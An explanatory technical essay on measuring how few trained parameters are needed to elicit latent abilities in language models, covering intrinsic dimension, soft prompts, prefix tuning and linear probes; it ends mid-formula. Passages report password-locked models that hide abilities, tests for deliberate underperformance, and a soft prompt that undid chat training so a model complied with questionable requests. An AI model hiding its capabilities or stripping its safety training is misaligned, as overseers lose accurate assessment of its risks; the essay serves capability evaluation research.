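# Counting the parameters needed to unlock a capability in a language model

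## What is counted, and what the count is meant to show

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters, left them all unchanged, and trained 13 new ones. The model's score on a test of school mathematics rose from 76% to 91%.

The figure of thirteen is an estimate of a minimal parameter count, the smallest number of trained parameters needed for a given model to reach a given score on a given task. Researchers measure such counts because a very small one suggests that the model already had most of the ability. A latent capability is one that a model does not show by default but does show after a small change to its input or weights. People who assess AI systems for danger want to find latent capabilities before someone else does.

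### Weights, training and the test

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The numbers it uses in that computation are its weights. Developers first set the weights by pre-training the model on an enormous body of text, then adjust them in later rounds. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on one task, and in full fine-tuning every weight may change. Most of the experiments relevant here instead use a frozen model, whose own weights stay fixed while training changes only a small added part. The numbers in that part are the trainable parameters.

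Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers. For a problem $x$ with a written solution $y$, it lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the next token of the solution. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own solutions, and each one earns a reward $R(y)$. For school mathematics the reward can be as simple as 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if not. Training then follows the gradient

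$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, R(y)\Big]$$

which makes rewarded solutions more probable. The choice of method matters a good deal at very small sizes: with SFT in place of RL, 13 parameters got the same model only to 83%. The explanation that Morris and colleagues offer, as a hypothesis, is that SFT pushes the model to absorb everything about a given solution, wording included, while a reward marks only whether the answer was right.

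The test was GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). About 7,500 are for training and 1,000 for testing. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies to share among 16 people, and the task is to find how many each person gets. The problems take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2% of the problems have serious errors, and one of the three samples they print seems to have one. The drinks in it add up to 22 cans out of 36, which leaves 14, but the answer given is 11.

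### The minimal parameter count

The definition needs four things held fixed: a model $M$, a task $T$ with a rule for scoring answers, a target score $s$, and a family of changes $F$. A family is a recipe that specifies, for each size $k$, which $k$ numbers training may change and how those numbers act on the model. Then

$$N(M,T,s,F) = \min\{\,k : \text{some training run over } k \text{ parameters in } F \text{ brings } M \text{ to a score of at least } s \text{ on } T\,\}$$

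If the untrained model already scores $s$, the count is zero. The count rises or stays the same as the target increases, and it falls or stays the same if the family is widened.

The family also has to be chosen without using the fine-tuned weights, because otherwise a single parameter could always match full fine-tuning. Suppose someone fully fine-tunes the model, draws a straight line from the old weights to the new ones, and defines a family whose only trainable parameter is the position along that line. That one parameter is enough to reach the full fine-tuned score, but the count leaves out the training that determined the line. Researchers therefore usually draw the fixed parts of a small change at random, or compute them from the model's own weights, before any training on the task.

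Any measured value is only an upper bound on $N$. A run that reaches $s$ with $k$ parameters shows that $N \le k$, provided the score would hold up on fresh problems. A run that fails shows very little, because a different learning rate, a different random seed or longer training might have worked, and nobody can try every combination.

Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, observed this problem in a toy case where theory gives a range for the correct count. A network with 20 hidden units generates the data, and one with 100 hidden units learns to imitate it, with training confined to $d$ randomly chosen directions. For data with 20 inputs, theory puts the number of directions needed to guarantee that a perfect solution exists between 460 and 520, and training succeeded inside that range. The range is 660 to 720 for 30 inputs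 and 1,060 to 1,120 for 50 inputs. In both cases training needed more directions than the top of the range, because the optimizer did not find solutions that existed in the smaller spaces. Araya and colleagues therefore treat the measured number as a property of both the optimizer and the problem.

The family is a further source of slack, since some quite different kind of change might do the job with fewer parameters. One could drop families altogether. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, do roughly that. (The hypothesis in their title is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and that later training merely surfaces it.) They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model's weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses those weights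 and scores at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This measures program length in bits, so it is a different quantity from $N$, but both are minimums, and a working example of either gives only an upper bound. The limitation is stricter for program length because no algorithm can compute the minimum in general. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* likewise presents its results in the abstract as upper bounds on the minimal number of parameters.

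### The recovered gap

A target score of 75% means one thing for a model that starts at 20% and another for a model that starts at 70%. The recovered gap corrects for the starting point. It is the gain from a small change divided by the gain from full fine-tuning:

$$G(k) = \frac{s_k - s_0}{s_{\text{full}} - s_0}$$

Here $s_0$ is the untrained score, $s_k$ the score after training $k$ parameters, and $s_{\text{full}}$ the score after full fine-tuning. On MATH500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, the model from the opening example scored 64.6% untrained, 74.6% with 13 trained parameters and 78.2% with full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters therefore recovered 10.0/13.6 of the gap, or about 74%. Training 196 parameters recovered 88%.

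The ratio is unreliable when full fine-tuning adds little. In the same round of experiments, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, 91.8% with 13 parameters trained and 91.7% with full fine-tuning, so the recovered gap was 103%. Full fine-tuning added only 3.5 points, so a few more or fewer correct answers would change that percentage a lot.

The untrained score in that comparison is 88.2%, but it was 76% in the opening example for the same model on the same benchmark. Morris and colleagues took the 88.2% and the full fine-tuning scores from an earlier study by another group. An untrained score evidently depends on the test set-up as well as the model, and the formula uses it twice.

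### Bringing an ability out and putting one in

Elicitation brings out an ability the model already has, by prompting, by scaffolding (software around the model that gives it tools or breaks up its work) or by training. Teaching is training that adds an ability the model lacked. Both raise the score, and both can start from the same point. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that demonstrated behaviour alone may not show whether an ability is latent or absent.

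*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes language models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. If the imitation is good, a locked model tested without the password gets the same score as the weak model, even though only the locked model has the ability.

A model can have latent abilities that nobody has hidden. Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all correct replies. A model that could produce any of them still has to work out which kind the task calls for. One example may be enough to show this, without teaching the model any arithmetic.

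Something similar may explain the 13 parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest, as one theory, that the knowledge needed for GSM8K was already in the weights and the model only had to change how it answered, perhaps by writing out longer working. An older result makes this plausible: when Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give the final answer with no intermediate steps, it solved 5.2% of the problems, compared with 20.6% when it wrote the steps out.

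The hope is that eliciting a capability a model already has requires training far fewer parameters than teaching it a new one, so that the count can distinguish two models that score the same before this training. This is a conjecture about how training works, and the definition of $N$ does not guarantee it. Donoway and colleagues study the same distinction using excess description length, the bits of generalizable information that a model takes from its training data.

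### Where the idea comes from

The method was first used to measure how hard a learning problem is, and did not involve language models. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) start with a toy problem that has 1,000 adjustable numbers. The first hundred must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on through ten groups. These ten conditions leave 990 independent directions in which one can move from any solution and still have a solution. The problem's intrinsic dimension is the remainder, 1,000 − 990 = 10.

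Nobody can do that subtraction for a real network, so Li and colleagues estimated the dimension by training in a restricted space:

$$\theta^{(D)} = \theta_0^{(D)} + P\,\theta^{(d)}$$

The vector $\theta^{(D)}$ holds all $D$ weights of the network, and $\theta_0^{(D)}$ holds their starting values. $P$ is a random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, fixed before training. Training changes only the $d$ numbers in $\theta^{(d)}$. They start at zero, so the network starts at $\theta_0^{(D)}$. Changing any one of them moves all the weights together along one random direction. The experimenter trains with a small $d$, repeats with larger values, and records the $d$ at which good solutions first appear. On the toy problem, this happens at the expected value, $d = 10$.

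The threshold for a good solution is a convention. Li and colleagues first tried requiring solutions to match the accuracy of ordinary training, but the measured dimension then varied widely. It could be nearly as high as $D$ when the comparison network was very well tuned, or much lower when the restriction happened to improve accuracy slightly. They settled on 90% of the ordinary score, which made the measurement less sensitive to training noise. By that standard, a network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 dimensions to classify handwritten digits. Across 20 networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, the dimension varied only by a factor of 1.33.

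Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the formula to language models and set $\theta_0^{(D)}$ to the pre-trained weights. Li's group had used a random starting point, so their $d$ described the difficulty of learning a task from scratch. With a pre-trained starting point, $d$ describes how much adjustment the task needs given what the model learned in pre-training, which is much closer to a measure of latent ability.

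For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, an ordinary random matrix with $d = 1{,}000$ would have taken up 1.42 terabytes, so Aghajanyan and colleagues used a structured random transform that never has to be stored whole. On MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, RoBERTa-Large reached the 90% mark with 207 parameters when the method included a trained scaling factor for each layer, and with 322 when it did not. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 with the scaling factors and 1,861 without them. They also trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured its dimension every 10,000 steps. The dimension kept falling as pre-training went on, although pre-training did not include the tasks used to measure it. They regarded all these figures as upper bounds and thought the true values were probably much lower.

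The 90% threshold is 90% of the full fine-tuned score, not of the gain from fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning reaches 85%, the threshold is 76.5% regardless of where the model started. A model that starts at 70% reaches it with a recovered gap of 43%. The convention fails for a model that is already strong. In the comparison above, full fine-tuning took the 7-billion-parameter model to 91.7% on GSM8K, so the threshold would be 82.5%. The model already scored 88.2% before fine-tuning, so its count would be zero.

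The whole-network projection and the 90% rule are now mainly of historical interest. Recent work on latent capabilities tends to make smaller, more targeted changes and report how much of the gap they recover. Some of the newer methods still use random matrices, including the one behind the 13-parameter result.

### Two questions for one number

Researchers hope to use the count to answer two questions. The first is how close a model is to an ability. This matters for safety because, according to the summary of *Bits That Count*, a model that already "knows" how to do something dangerous poses a very different risk from one that truly lacks the capability, even if neither does it when asked.

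The count is also meant to show how easily someone could bring the ability out. Donoway and colleagues note that a latent ability may take minimal data and compute to elicit, so people with few resources could do it. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

A small parameter count is more direct evidence that a capability is near than that it is easy to elicit. The elicitation cost is the data, compute, skill and access an actor needs, and the number of trained parameters is at most a part of it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues state that they measure the final program and leave out the procedure that produced it. The count of 13 parameters also leaves out the procedure. To find those parameters, Morris and colleagues needed the model's weights and 7,500 problems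 with an answer key. In a single run, the model went through the problems three times and attempted each one four times per pass, writing about 90,000 solutions in total. They also tried seven learning rates.

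## Changing only the input with soft prompts and prefixes

The minimum number of parameters depends on which kinds of changes the experimenter allows. The most conservative kind changes only the input and leaves every weight fixed. Ordinary prompting does this with words. Before doing any arithmetic, the model replaces each token with a vector from a table, called the token's embedding. A soft prompt adds a short series of extra vectors among these embeddings, with values learned through training.

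### Training the vectors and counting them

Write $E(x_1), \dots, E(x_n)$ for the embeddings of the input and $p_1, \dots, p_m$ for the soft prompt. The frozen model then computes on

$$[\,p_1, \dots, p_m,\; E(x_1), \dots, E(x_n)\,]$$

The vectors $p$ start at arbitrary values and are shared by every example of the task. At each training step, the experimenter runs a batch of examples through the model with the soft prompt and computes the loss. Backpropagation through all the frozen layers then computes how a small change in each number of the soft prompt would affect the loss. The optimizer adjusts only these numbers, moving them a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

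The trained vectors need not match the embedding of any real word. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), which uses learned prefixes to test how stable a frozen model's answers to syllogisms are, treats the nearest real tokens as a rough diagnostic at best. The study also tried ordinary phrases in the same position, which sometimes changed individual answers but did not reproduce the transfer of the learned prefixes.

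A soft prompt enters at the bottom of the model, and the frozen layers determine what becomes of it higher up. Prefix tuning intervenes at every layer. In an attention layer, each position in the text compares its own query vector with the key vectors of the positions available to it, and takes a weighted average of their value vectors. Prefix tuning, as Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, describe it, adds trained entries to the keys and values of every attention layer. For $m$ tokens, width $d$ and $L$ layers, the counts are

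$$k_{\text{soft}} = m\,d \qquad\qquad k_{\text{prefix}} = 2\,m\,d\,L$$

The 410-million-parameter model in Pythia, an openly released family of language models of different sizes, has 24 layers and embeddings of 1,024 numbers each. A soft prompt of 16 tokens for this model has 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 trainable parameters, and a prefix of the same length has 16 × 1,024 × 24 × 2 = 786,432. The shortest possible soft prompt is one vector of 1,024 numbers, so neither method can measure a count as low as the 13 parameters of Morris and colleagues.

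The factor of two in a prefix's parameter count comes from the convention of training the key and value separately. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, halve the count by training one vector per position and layer, which the frozen matrices turn into a key and a value. The count can also depend on whether it is taken during or after training. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (2024) describes the usual practice of training the prefix through a reparameterization, for stability, and keeping only the finished vectors. If the reparameterization is a larger network, training changes more parameters than the finished prefix contains.

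### Nordby's conditional distance

An independent researcher, Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposed the length of a soft prompt as a measure of how far a model is from a behaviour. Each soft token is a condition on the model's predictions, hence the name conditional distance. For a model $M$, task data $D$ and loss threshold $T$,

$$C(M,D,T) = \min\{\,n : L(M,D,n) \le T\,\}$$

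where $L(M,D,n)$ is the loss with $n$ trained soft tokens. This is the minimal parameter count with soft prompts as the family, loss in place of score and tokens in place of parameters.

Many tasks have no natural threshold. For those, Nordby uses conditional saturation, the smallest number of tokens after which one more would not meaningfully improve the loss. The experiments test 1, 4, 16 and 64 tokens, so they can locate a saturation point only roughly.

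Nordby ran everything on one consumer graphics card, with Pythia models of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. These are some of the losses, with the number of soft tokens across the top:

| Task and model | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a 1-token string (410M) | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a 9-token string (410M) | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
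| Predict the token 8 places further on (410M) | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a path on a small grid (410M) | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess moves (160M) | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

A four-token prompt was enough for all three Pythia models to repeat a single token almost perfectly. Repeating a nine-token string took 64 prompt tokens. Pathfinding performance seems to level off near 16 tokens, but Nordby declines to name a saturation point because most of the larger models' losses were still falling when training stopped. The 64-token prompt did worse than the 16-token one in two of the three models, probably because training was unfinished. Outputs were also uneven. The 410M model solved one sample board perfectly but labeled another, solvable board unsolvable.

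Chess kept improving with many more tokens. The 160M model's loss fell to 0.944 with 256 tokens, 0.9215 with 512 and 0.9101 with 1,024, while the 70M model stopped improving at around 512. But even the best models struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suspects that they have no significant latent chess ability, only mechanisms that a prompt can repurpose for surface features such as the format of a move. Nordby also suggests that some ability may exist but be sensitive to the notation. Either way, a model can meet a loss threshold without being able to do the task. If Nordby had set $T$ at 1.0, the 160M model would have passed with 256 tokens despite being unable to play a game.

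The token counts for pathfinding and chess also understate the number of trained parameters. In those two tasks the prompt had to vary with conditions, such as the ratings of the two players, so Nordby trained a small network for each soft token, with a hidden layer of 128 units, to compute the token's vector from the conditions. With two conditions, each token in the 410M model requires roughly 132,000 trained parameters, so the 16-token pathfinding prompt requires 2.1 million. The 512-token chess prompt for the 70M model requires about 34 million, nearly half the size of the model. These results are hard to compare with the repetition results, where one token in the 70M model requires 512 parameters.

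Width also complicates comparisons between models. Nordby notes that Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, who introduced this form of prompt tuning in 2021, found that larger models tended to need shorter prompts. The 410M model does reach diminishing returns earlier when predicting eight places ahead, but each of its soft tokens has twice as many numbers as one in the 70M model, so a shorter prompt may not mean fewer parameters.

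Two of the tests are relevant to whether a model is concealing ability. In one, Nordby trained soft prompts for next-token prediction on the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. If the prompts had improved prediction, that might have meant that a model was predicting less well than it could. They did not improve it. The 410M model's loss was 2.64 without a prompt and 2.66 with every prompt length tried.

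The other test was whether a prompt could undo TinyLlama's chat training. On general web text, the chat version's loss was initially 0.0245 higher than the original model's. With 64 soft tokens added to each model, the difference was 0.0087. The prompted chat model kept some of its dialogue habits but was far more likely to comply with questionable requests. Nordby takes this as evidence that fine-tuning is often shallow.

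### Why restrict the change to the input

Nordby prefers soft prompts to LoRA (a method that adds small trained matrices to the weights) because LoRA changes how the model works internally and may create an ability the model did not have. An evaluator who wants to know what some input could bring out of the model would then get the wrong answer. Nordby objects to prefix tuning for the same reason, since it also acts on the internal layers.

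Nordby also argues that the workings of a model trained by gradient descent cannot stay hidden from soft prompts, because soft prompts are trained with the same kind of optimizer. The experiments don't support a claim that strong. With 64 soft tokens, the 70M model had a loss of 0.32 on repeating a five-token string and 0.005 on repeating a nine-token one, even though the shorter string should not be harder. Nordby attributes this to unstable training, but if the optimizer can miss a solution to a task this easy, it can also miss solutions to other tasks.

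Nordby acknowledges such problems. Results are sensitive to training settings, and the best settings may change with the task and the prompt length. Long prompts take longer to train, so stopping early can make them look worse than they are, and they work only if the model can attend to all of their tokens accurately. Differences between datasets can be mistaken for differences in ability. The largest obstacle was limited computing power. Because of it, training on most tasks did not reach convergence, and Nordby explored few settings.

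### What a prefix cannot do

Whether changing only the input could add an ability is partly a mathematical question. Petrov, Torr and Bibi studied it using prefix tuning because it is the most general of the three methods. Every text prompt corresponds to some soft prompt, and every soft prompt to some prefix, so a limit on prefixes applies to all three. These correspondences do not hold in reverse. When Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, they got 24,426 distinct completions. They found 46,812 by varying a single soft vector, without searching exhaustively.

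Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$ of the text, and let $t_i$ be the resulting output of one attention head. Now add one prefix vector $s$, and let $\alpha_i$ be the share of attention that position $i$ gives to it. Since the shares must sum to 1, all the others shrink by the same factor:

$$A'_{ij} = (1-\alpha_i)\,A_{ij} \qquad\qquad t'_i = \alpha_i\, W_V s + (1-\alpha_i)\, t_i$$

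where $W_V$ is the frozen matrix that produces values. Suppose a position gives 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another. If the prefix takes half the attention, the words get 30% and 15%, and the first still gets twice as much as the second. No choice of $s$ can change that ratio. All the prefix does to the output is shrink it and add a vector whose direction is the same whatever the text. With $m$ prefix vectors, the addition can vary within a space of at most $m$ dimensions.

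This holds strictly only for a single layer whose text inputs are unchanged. The added vector can shift attention in later layers. However, for a simplified pair of layers, Petrov and colleagues show that each new term in the attention scores depends on a single text position. Full fine-tuning can also change the term that depends on two positions jointly.

In one experiment, a small one-layer transformer learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning brought it to 85% on descending order, but a prefix of one vector left it at 0%. Descending order requires attending to the largest digits first, and the model's single head had learned to attend to the smallest.

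Prefixes worked much better when the model had already learned the skill. Petrov and colleagues trained another one-layer model to sort digits in ascending order, sort them in descending order, add one to each, or add two to each. The task was chosen at random for each example, and nothing in the input showed which one it was. The model scored around 25% on each task. Training a prefix for any one of them raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model, a prefix of ten vectors reached 93% accuracy on a task absent from training, sorting in ascending order and then adding one. The same method got 1% on the double histogram task, which replaces each element with the number of times it occurs in the sequence.

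The small number of parameters does not explain that failure. LoRA at its smallest rank, applied to a four-layer model with the same pretraining, reached 92% on the double histogram, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters got 0%. This is good evidence for Nordby's worry about LoRA, at least in toy models. It also suggests that Nordby was too quick to group prefix tuning with LoRA.

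Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) derive a related limit from probability theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They argue that a well-trained model has something like a probability distribution over the tasks it met in training, and that a prompt acts as evidence about which task is at hand. Enough evidence can single out one task, but it usually cannot leave the probability split evenly between two.

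To test this, they trained small networks to predict flips of coins whose bias varied at random. Six soft tokens made the networks predict optimally for a coin with a bias of 0.2, which no sequence of six real tokens could do. Each soft token had 128 numbers, so the prompt used 768 to convey what amounts to a single number, the bias. For a coin equally likely to have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, soft prompts helped but fell short of optimal prediction, even with 25 tokens. Full fine-tuning reached it, as did LoRA on the transformer.

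### Universality theorems

Other theoretical results seem to contradict this. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), the same three Oxford researchers proved that prefixing a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute every computable function, given the right prompt for each.

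In his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) recounts looking for a function that prompting could not express, failing to find one, and ending up proving the opposite. This proof is compatible with the earlier paper's result because the universal construction works through the text's attention to the prefix and leaves the text's attention to itself unchanged. Even so, the thesis calls prefix tuning "potentially less expressive" than full fine-tuning, whereas the earlier paper called it strictly less expressive.

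Hsu and Lai's construction shows how a prefix can do this, and it works even in a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights. They start from an old statistical method that estimates a function at $x$ by averaging its known values $y_i$ at sample points $x_i$, with nearby points weighted more heavily:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\; y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}}$$

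The constant $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Attention is also an average with exponential weights, so Hsu and Lai choose each soft token to make its attention score match one exponent, up to terms that cancel, and its value match one $y_i$. Each token must satisfy a few linear equations, which almost always have a solution when the weights are random and the network is wide enough. The network then uses the soft prompt as a lookup table with one entry per token.

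A network with random weights has no latent ability to elicit in any useful sense, so a long soft prompt that succeeds may have supplied the ability itself. Storing a function as a table in the prompt takes many tokens, however. For a reasonably smooth function of ten variables, the approximation rate implies that halving the squared error takes about 64 times as many tokens. The prompt vectors must also grow as the accuracy improves.

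That growth helps to reconcile the theorem with a result from Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*. They prove that if the vectors are limited in size, any given transformer can absorb only a limited amount of new information from a prompt, regardless of its length. Below that limit, the number of input-output pairs it can memorize grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. They also calculate that an earlier universal construction would need a prompt of length greater than $10^{10^{640}}$ to memorize two pairs of two tokens each.

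Experiments on untrained networks give mixed results on how much a prompt can do without pre-training. Genewein and colleagues used soft prompting to make an untrained transformer predict coin flips nearly optimally, although performance fell off quickly on sequences longer than those used in tuning. Soft prompting barely helped an untrained LSTM, an older recurrent design. On language tasks, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that prefix tuning on a randomly initialized GPT-2 barely beat always guessing the most common answer. Much of a soft prompt's success on coin flips could therefore come from the prompt and the architecture, while pre-training made most of the difference for GPT-2 on language tasks.

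### When no number of tokens suffices

If prompts of every length fail, Nordby concludes only that the model may not support the behaviour through its input. Petrov and colleagues go a little further and suggest that if prefix tuning fails, the model probably lacks one of the skills the task needs. The universality theorems do not refute either reading, because they show only that suitable prompts exist for some transformer, or for almost every random network of one simple kind. An evaluator has one particular trained model, and Petrov's thesis leaves open whether models trained on internet text have the universal property.

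In particular cases, it has been proved that no soft prompt can work. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs small datasets that a single-layer transformer cannot memorize with a soft prompt of any length. For a large model and a realistic task, though, the claim that no number of tokens is enough means in practice that none of the lengths tried worked, and the optimizer may have failed to find a soft prompt that does.

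Even if no soft prompt can unlock an ability, a small change to the weights might. A prefix could not learn the double histogram task, but LoRA could with the same number of parameters. In the coin experiment, the networks had been trained on coins of every bias, yet no soft prompt could make them produce an even mixture of two coins, while changing their weights could. Someone who has a model's weights can choose whichever method works, so the failure of a soft prompt is weak evidence about what that person could do.

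Soft prompts can help show what someone who can only type is unable to unlock. Any text prompt is also a possible soft prompt of the same length, so if the best soft prompt fails, every text prompt of that length fails in the same position. Searching the text prompts directly is no substitute, because Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A soft prompt that succeeds does not show that a text prompt would, since it may have no counterpart in words, and a user without access to the embeddings could not enter it.

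## Reading an ability out with a linear probe

A linear probe applies a simple formula to the numbers that a frozen model computes on the way to its output. Unlike a soft prompt, it doesn't change the model's input. If the probe gives the right answer where the model writes a wrong one, those numbers may have contained the right answer.

### Fitting the probe

Each layer of a language model computes a vector for each token of the text. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations, and the length of a vector is the model's width $d$. To fit a probe, an experimenter chooses a layer and a position, often the last token of the prompt, runs labelled examples through the frozen model and saves the vector $h$ for each one. For a yes-or-no label $y$, the probe is

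$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weight vector $w$ and the number $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The experimenter then scores the probe on examples that were not used in training.

For a model of width 4,096, such as Llama-3-8B, this probe has 4,097 trainable parameters. With $K$ classes, a probe usually has one weight vector and one constant per class, for a total of $K(d+1)$ parameters, or 8,194 for two classes. The probabilities for two classes depend only on the difference between the classes' parameters, so the larger probe is no more expressive than the smaller one. Experimenters commonly fit a probe at every layer and keep the best, but the parameter count doesn't include this choice of layer.

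A probe's parameter count means something slightly different from a soft prompt's. With a soft prompt, the model itself does the task. Fitting a probe doesn't change what the model writes, so any correct answers come from the probe.

### Present, easy to extract, or used

A good probe score might support the claim that the activations contain some information, that the information is easy to extract, or that the model uses it to act.

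The claim that a model's activations contain the information needed to answer a question is nearly trivial. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) builds on an earlier argument that, under a weak assumption, a model's activations hold as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise point to proofs that a transformer's activations preserve everything in its input. The question "Is Lyon the capital of France?" determines its own answer, so activations that preserve the question also determine the answer, even in a model that has learned no geography. A large enough classifier could learn the geography itself and answer correctly from those activations.

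This is why researchers prefer simple probes. If a linear formula is enough to read out the answer, the model must have already done most of the computation needed to get from the question to the answer.

To find out whether the model uses the information, an experimenter has to change the activations and measure the effect on the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts a 2021 experiment by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the information that probes had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. A probe's score did not reliably indicate how much the model's task depended on that information. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) attributes part of the problem to how probes are fitted. Because of sampling noise, even directions that the network ignores correlate slightly with the label, and a probe chosen only for its predictions can exploit those correlations. The paper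 suggests choosing the strength of the penalty on a probe's weights by how well interventions along the probe's direction work.

Interventions can also fail. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tried to push a model's activations towards a different answer, but this changed none of 400 answers in a preliminary check. The study drew no conclusion from this result about whether the model used the decoded answer.

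### Control tasks

Suppose a probe labels words with their parts of speech almost perfectly. The activations may make the labels easy to read, or the probe may have memorized a label for each word during its own training. To measure how much a probe can memorize, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. Each occurrence of a word kept its tag, whatever the context. No language model has learned these tags, so the probe has to. Selectivity is the difference in accuracy:

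$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with a width of 1,024. The table compares linear probes with small neural networks with one hidden layer. Its weight counts exclude the constants.

| Probe | Weights | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46,080 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
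| Linear, rank 10 | 10,690 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 1,069,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 10,690 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by a tenth of a point on real tags, but its score on random tags suggests that capacity alone could explain the gain. The linear probe also memorized a good deal. The two smallest probes have the same number of weights, but one is twice as selective as the other, so the parameter count alone does not determine how much a probe can learn by itself.

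A probe's accuracy and selectivity also depend on the representation it reads. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe there relied more on word identity.

A probe's success on random tags may not come entirely from the probe itself. In *Probing via Prompting*, a probe built from a trained prefix scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* therefore rejects the assumption that random labels keep the model's contribution out of the result.

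Control tasks remain useful when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation vector from a model's written reasoning into another run would make that run succeed. Vectors from early positions worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position. The study scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

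### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score a probe by the fewest bits needed to transmit the labels, instead of by the number of correct answers. A sender has the activations and the labels, and a receiver has only the activations. If both have the same probe, sending a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The receiver does not start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits it needs to obtain one.

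In the online code, it enters through the data. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any probe. Both sides train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ classes and blocks ending at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the codelength is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

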